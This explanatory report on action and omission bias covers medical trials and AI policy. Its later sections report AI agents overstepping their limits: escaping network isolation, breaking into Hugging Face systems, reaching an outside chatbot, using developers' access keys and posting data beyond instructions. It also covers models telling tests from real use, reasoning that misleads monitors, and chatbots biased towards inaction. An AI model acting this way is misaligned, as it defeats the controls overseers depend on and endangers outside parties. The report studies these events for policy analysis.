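ProtecT, a British trial, directly compared waiting with treatment. Between 1999 and 2009, 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 had a blood test for PSA, a protein that can be a sign of prostate cancer. Doctors found localised cancer in 2,664 men who were fit for treatment, and the trial randomly assigned 1,643 of them to surgery, radiotherapy or "active monitoring", a form of active surveillance. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) report the outcomes after a median of 15 years.

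| Outcome | Active monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Died of any cause | 124 (22.8%) | 117 (21.2%) | 115 (21.1%) |
| Cancer spread (metastases) | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Had surgery or radiotherapy | 333 (61.1%) | 500 (90.4%) | 504 (92.5%) |

The differences in deaths from prostate cancer could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.53). But there were so few deaths that the trial can't rule out a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval for surgery runs from a death rate about two-thirds lower to one about two-fifths higher. If we take the raw figures at face value, assigning about 105 men to surgery would prevent one death from prostate cancer over 15 years.

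In the trial, the cancer spread about twice as often in men who waited. Treatment harmed urinary and sexual function, and Cancerworld reports from a companion analysis that this harm may last up to 12 years. A fully informed man could reasonably choose either option, so choosing surgery is not necessarily a sign of commission bias.

The monitoring group does show a hint of the bias. About 30% of these men had switched to surgery or radiotherapy within three years, and 55% within ten. Hamdy and colleagues note that the early switches often came without evidence of progression, and they suspect that patients or their doctors were anxious. A PSA rise of at least 50% within a year triggered a review, as did any concern raised by the patient or doctor. Surgeons in Britain's public hospitals draw a salary, so fees per operation are an unlikely explanation.

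Some of that anxiety may have been justified. Of the 104 men whose cancer spread, 53 had started in the lowest-risk grade. Doctors couldn't reliably tell which men could safely go without treatment, and the trial did not use the MRI scans that now help them judge this.

These results apply to men whose cancer was found by a PSA test while it was still confined to the prostate, and who could expect to live at least ten more years. The policy was to watch and treat later if necessary, so the results don't show that most men could safely go without treatment forever. In an older Scandinavian trial of men with symptoms, radical treatment had consistent benefits over watchful waiting. Age may also matter. Among ProtecT's men aged 65 or over, 12 of the 205 assigned to monitoring died of prostate cancer, compared with 6 of 200 assigned to surgery and 6 of 204 to radiotherapy. Hamdy and colleagues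 advise caution about this pattern, which did not appear in two other trials.

The COMET trial addressed a similar question about ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells line the milk ducts of the breast. Doctors diagnose an estimated 50,000 cases a year, and nearly all the patients have surgery, which can cause chronic pain, according to Healio's *Active monitoring safe for some patients with low-risk ductal carcinoma in situ* (2024). COMET randomly assigned 995 patients aged 40 or over with low- or intermediate-grade disease to the usual treatment or to monitoring, with surgery if invasive cancer developed.

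After two years, immediate surgery had not reduced the incidence of invasive cancer, as an editorial quoted in DCIS 411's *Latest DCIS Research* points out. One investigator told Healio that operating only on patients who develop invasive cancer could reduce surgery by 80% over that period.

Two years is too short to establish which strategy is better, as The ASCO Post's *Some Patients With Low-Risk Ductal Carcinoma in Situ* acknowledges. In ProtecT, nearly half of the deaths from prostate cancer came after almost 13 years, so an answer might take that long, though breast disease may progress at a different rate. For now, COMET is evidence that waiting is safe in the short term for patients at low risk.

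### Refusing a vaccine

Some standard examples of omission bias also come from medicine. Scientific American describes an online study in which 2,400 people imagined a flu outbreak with a 10% chance of killing them. A new vaccine would protect them but carried a 5% chance of death. Some people refused it, even though it would have halved their risk of dying.

Participants were more likely to choose the vaccine when they played a parent deciding for a child, a doctor advising a patient or a medical director setting guidelines. These were volunteers playing a role, so real doctors may not behave the same way. The result suggests that responsibility for others can push people towards acting, which in this case was the better option.

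The pattern was similar when the choice was whether to have chemotherapy for cancer. This seems to conflict with the surgery experiments, in which people accepted treatment too readily. But Fagerlin and colleagues also found people much less willing to take medication than to have an operation, so a cancer diagnosis doesn't make people equally eager for every treatment. Norm theory may partly explain why. People may see an operation as the normal response to a tumour, while a healthy person who takes a deadly vaccine has done something unusual and easy to regret.

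The same patient might refuse a useful injection and insist on an operation that won't help, so a doctor who knows only that patients are biased can't tell whether to encourage treatment or discourage it.

### Fees, lawsuits and uncertainty

Doctors tend to blame incentives for overtreatment. Chiu and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 physicians in which the most common explanation was fear of malpractice suits, followed by pressure from patients. Both explanations are plausible. A patient can, for instance, sue much more easily over a missed cancer than over an unnecessary scan. But doctors may be more comfortable blaming lawyers and patients than the fees for procedures, so their ranking is somewhat suspect.

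Surgeons earn income from operating. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* says that productivity targets, patients' expectations and the prestige of surgery also reinforce commission bias. In this report, targets and prestige are classed as incentives to act. Calling their effects a bias would suggest the wrong remedy, because when a surgeon operates to meet a target, it is the target that needs to change.

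Some preference for action seems to remain even when the incentives to act are weak. The surgeons interviewed for *Action ethical dilemmas in surgery* said that overtreatment occurs because it is easier to act than to refrain, though they also found it difficult to refuse patients' wishes. The ear-tube experiment also suggests such a preference, since its cases were invented and no parents were present.

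Uncertainty about which cancers will spread probably explains much of the remaining overtreatment. When half the cancers that spread looked low-risk at the start, a careful doctor may treat many men to protect a few, which can be reasonable if the treatment is mild enough. ProtecT mattered because it measured this tradeoff, which doctors had previously had to guess. No study here measures how much overtreatment each cause produces, so the share due to commission bias is unknown.

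### Making it easier to wait

Warning patients about the bias may backfire, because patients who trust a surgeon more for being candid will find it harder to discount the surgeon's advice. Researchers studied conversations between 219 men with prostate cancer and their surgeons. In 35 cases the surgeon admitted a bias towards operating, which the researchers expected would make patients more trusting and more likely to choose surgery. The increase in trust is in the headline of University of Utah Health's *When Doctors Admit Bias, Patients Are More Likely to Trust Them* (2016).

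Tools that lay out the options look more promising. In a pilot study at Thomas Jefferson University, men with low-risk prostate cancer who used an online decision tool were more likely to choose active surveillance, according to Medical Xpress. Pilots are small, and there is better evidence that decision aids improve patients' knowledge than that they help patients make choices that match their values. The shoulder-surgery review recommends a "consider doing nothing" checklist, in which the surgical team pauses before booking an operation, but it does not measure how many operations this would prevent.

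Another approach is to give people something harmless to do. *Evidencing general acceptability of open-label placebo use for tackling overtreatment* examines whether the public would accept placebos that doctors openly identify as placebos. Even if the public accepts them, they reduce overtreatment only when patients take them in place of unnecessary drugs.

Active surveillance may work partly for the same reason. *Living with Cancer under watch and wait*, a review of interviews with patients, found that some saw waiting as a sensible way to preserve their quality of life, while others felt neglected. Scheduled tests give those patients visible care, and an agreed trigger for treatment gives them a reason not to reopen the decision every time they worry.

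Monitoring also has the best-measured effect of any of these remedies. In the ProtecT trial, 39% of the men assigned to monitoring had still not had surgery or radiotherapy after 15 years, compared with fewer than 10% of those assigned to either treatment. About half of the men who switched from monitoring to treatment did so within the first three years, often with no sign that the cancer had progressed.

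## AI policy and safety work

People arguing about artificial intelligence (AI) often disagree about which option counts as action, whereas a doctor and a patient can usually agree that surgery is the action and monitoring is the alternative. When a government orders a company to stop training a model, the government is doing more than before and the company is doing less. Supporters of continued training can therefore accuse the government of action bias, while opponents can accuse a company that keeps training of the same thing.

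### A pause at OpenAI

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) was doing a training exercise that involved searching at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, when it exploited a misconfigured network service to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers. *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the company's account, and *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, summarises the events.

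OpenAI's pause was a departure that needed a reason if continued training is the normal course, but if developers should normally train only after showing that training is safe, the departure was resuming training on 1 October. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause on 28 September, argued for something close to the safety-first view. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run. President Trump preferred to treat continued training as normal, telling reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

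It is also hard to tell why OpenAI stopped, because accounts of the timing differ. According to Condon, the decision came hours after the company disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, which suggests that OpenAI wanted to be seen responding. By OpenAI's own dates, the pause began five days before the disclosure. That makes public pressure a less likely explanation, though the company may have known that bad publicity was coming.

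OpenAI's pause in training would be action bias, or omission bias, only if continuing had the better expected result, and nobody has published an estimate of that. Later events give little reason to think OpenAI waited too long. Three weeks after training resumed, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

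Anthropic, a rival developer, had already reached a different conclusion about its own models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August Anthropic argued a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, citing a 186-page risk report. Both companies were heading for stock market listings at the time. Investors might reward a company for looking careful or for shipping quickly, so the incentives don't show which of the two was biased.

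### Acting on thin evidence

Governments deciding when to regulate AI face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), gave a stronger warning about waiting, saying that after a sudden leap in capabilities it might be too late to reduce the risk at all.

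Bengio and colleagues point out that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and implement. A legislature that waits for evidence before starting work adds those years to the wait. But rapid progress can also make early rules obsolete. Some current rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which such a threshold doesn't count.

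The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against drastic early measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did, which leaves time to adapt. They argue that drastic measures to control a superintelligent system would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, for example by concentrating power in a few hands. They would rather governments reduce the uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

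This argument is about consequences, and it would hold even if policymakers had no psychological bias towards action. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) do make the psychological claim, though about frightening risks in general rather than AI. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, they argue that vivid dangers lead people to neglect how unlikely those dangers are, and that action bias is a likely result.

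In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing AI down can gain valuable time. They object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI. Although a ban is an action, the motive they criticise is attachment to the present state, so "status quo bias" would be a better name for the mistake than "action bias".

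The main objection to waiting for evidence is that people can keep demanding more of it and never act. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and that the prediction prompted people to look. They also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report what AI systems do and what goes wrong.

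Narayanan and Kapoor also want better information, so the two sides are closer than they appear. They disagree mostly about what could happen before that information is available. Unlike someone who expects decades of gradual change, someone who thinks AI might cause an irreversible disaster within a few years will accept a fair number of bad rules to avoid it.

### What a year of waiting is worth

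An invented example shows how much that disagreement matters. Suppose a government is considering a safety rule that is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 8 units of harm. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, so it is better than having no rule.

The government could instead wait a year, find out which kind of rule it is, and adopt it only if it is good. Waiting reduces the gain from a good rule by some amount L, because the rule would have protected people during that year. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (10 − L). If L is 2, waiting is worth 4 and is better than acting now, but if L is 9, it is worth only 0.5 and acting now is better. The two options are equal when L is 8.

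Two legislators who agree about the rule itself can disagree about timing without either being biased, if one estimates L at 2 and the other at 9. To diagnose action bias, an observer would have to know that a legislator believed L was below 8, had nothing to gain from the vote, and voted for the rule anyway.

The example overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that the government always has an answer after a year. Suppose L is 4 and the government gets an answer only with probability q. If it does, waiting is worth 3. If it doesn't, adopting the rule late would be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 = −1, so the government drops the rule and gets 0. Waiting is then worth 3q, which beats acting now only if q is above one third. This is the strongest point in favour of Casper and colleagues' position, since a government that waits without collecting evidence accepts the loss from delay without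 getting the information that would justify it.

Another assumption in the example is that the government can't undo a bad rule. If it could adopt the rule now, learn the answer within the year and repeal a bad one after R units of harm, acting would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × R. That is better than waiting whenever R is smaller than L. A rule that is easy to repeal can therefore be worth trying on weak evidence, which is why Bengio and colleagues' worry about entrenchment matters.

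### Colorado and California

Colorado seems to have acted too early in regulating AI. In May 2024 it enacted a law requiring companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending don't discriminate. Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed it and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. By August 2025 they had not agreed on changes, and they postponed the law to the end of June 2026.

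In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost and might give the public a false sense of security. He also asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. That September, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law along those lines.

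Colorado's law had a built-in delay of almost two years, and passing a law with a distant start date can be a sensible way to force the parties to negotiate. The contrast with California therefore doesn't necessarily show that Colorado had an action bias or that California knew the value of waiting. If the law did little harm before it was postponed, R was small. The postponement might have happened because legislators had learned something or because companies had lobbied well.

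California's year of waiting seems to have done little harm, partly because no disaster happened that SB 1047 would have prevented. Nobody knew this when Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so the veto was a good decision only if L looked small at the time. He also had other incentives to veto it, since many of the companies that opposed the bill are based in his state. The two laws deal with different problems, discrimination and catastrophe, so even a clear success for one approach would be little evidence about the other.

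### Votes for visible action

Politicians may act at the wrong time because voters reward them for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though the paper estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about 15 dollars of later damage.

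This gives politicians an incentive to act, and they can follow it without being biased. Voters may not be biased towards action either, since they can see a relief cheque but not a flood that a levee prevented. The incentive leads to too little action before a disaster and too much after one. If it carries over to AI, legislators will neglect unglamorous work such as training inspectors, then pass a law quickly after an accident.

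### The unilateralist's curse

People can also act too often when nobody has a bias or an incentive to act. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups that share the same good aims and can each carry out a project alone. Each group judges whether the project would help, and each is sometimes wrong. The project goes ahead if even one group thinks it should, so the outcome depends on the judgment of the most optimistic group.

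Suppose five groups could each carry out a harmful project, and each has a 16% chance of misjudging it as good. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. The project therefore has a 58% chance of going ahead, even though each group has an 84% chance of judging it correctly.

Safety work is vulnerable to action bias when it can backfire. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, which developers do partly to find out how dangerous a model is. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several companies run tests of this kind, and each decides for itself whether its containment is good enough, so a misjudgement by any one of them can be enough to get an outside company hacked.

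The July breach is an imperfect example of the curse, because OpenAI may have been right to test but done it badly, and a company that never tested would not know what its models could do. A second case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings guide its further training. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and critics later argued that it had sped up a commercial race by making chatbots more useful. Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that companies would have found other ways to make chatbots useful, so the speed-up was small. If he is right, holding back would have achieved little. The curse does most harm when one group's decision to act or hold back changes what happens.

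Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that a group should give weight to the fact that others in the same position have held back. Giving every group a veto would go too far, because if five groups each had an independent 16% chance of misjudging a good project as bad, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of them would block it.

### One step and no more

People sometimes do one thing about a risk and then stop, even though further steps would help. The psychologist Elke Weber named this *single-action bias*, after research on how farmers respond to the climate. In a study of Argentine farmers, those who could store grain on the farm were less likely to use irrigation or crop insurance. The first step may relieve the worry that would have motivated the others. But a farmer with a full grain store may also need insurance less, or have less money left to buy it, so the pattern doesn't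 prove a bias.

Single-action bias means trusting the first step too much and doing too little afterwards. Newsom's worry about giving the public a false sense of security is a version of it. A company could make the same mistake by relying on one safeguard. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that isolation alone could not contain a capable model, and 日本時事新聞 describes four overlapping protections: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. A company doing only enough to reassure itself would probably have chosen a less demanding measure.

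### What AI models recommend, and what they do

Many people now ask AI models for advice, so a model's bias toward action or inaction matters. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to moral dilemmas. The models usually endorsed inaction, and they had a stronger omission bias than the people.

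In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. Such a model might say no when a user asks whether to report a colleague, and no again when the user asks whether to keep quiet, so its advice depends on how the question is worded. Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. They compared versions of models and found that the biases probably come from the extra training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

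The tested models date from 2024, and answering a question is different from working as an agent. The incidents of 2026 look more like action bias. In one case that Condon describes, OpenAI's agents found freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and went beyond their instructions by posting it elsewhere on the internet. In another, agents looking for education data found and used developers' access keys, although they obtained only public information.

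These cases can't establish an action bias, because companies investigate agents that do too much and seldom hear about agents that do too little. The tonsil study was one-sided in a similar way. Training may also reward an agent for completing its task by any route that works, which is closer to an incentive than to a preference for acting. A fair test would include equal numbers of tasks in which the agent should intervene and tasks in which it should leave things alone, and would count both kinds of error.

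### Deciding in advance when to act

Some developers try to avoid deciding under pressure by making *if-then commitments*, which state what the company will do if a model reaches a stated level of danger. These commitments resemble the agreed triggers for treatment in active surveillance. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has committed to pausing development of a model's capabilities if it can't reach the required level of security, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

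A commitment like this can restrain both biases, because it gives a company a reason not to react to every alarming headline and makes inaction harder to defend once the trigger condition is met. It also partly addresses the evidence dilemma, because a government or company can do the slow work of choosing a response before the evidence arrives.

Committing in advance to act when a model crosses a threshold only works for dangers that have a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts and met the company's "High" threshold for hacking ability, which triggered additional safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts but triggered no protocol, because Anthropic had no threshold for hacking. Anthropic still chose to limit the model to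 selected organisations, but it had not committed to doing so in advance.

A test also has to detect the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what the model is pursuing.

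Someone then has to carry out the response. In August 2026 OpenAI said that, after a highest-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In September they took two and a half hours to stop the agent that had reached the outside chatbot. That alert may not have counted as highest priority, but if it did, they took about five times as long as the rule allowed. OpenAI has since built a central control system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but people still have to decide to give the order.

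Competition makes the decision harder. Bengio and colleagues warn that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less careful rivals. They also find little evidence so far on how well voluntary safety measures work over time. A company is more likely to act on an expensive trigger if its competitors have the same one, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not have the same triggers in April 2026.
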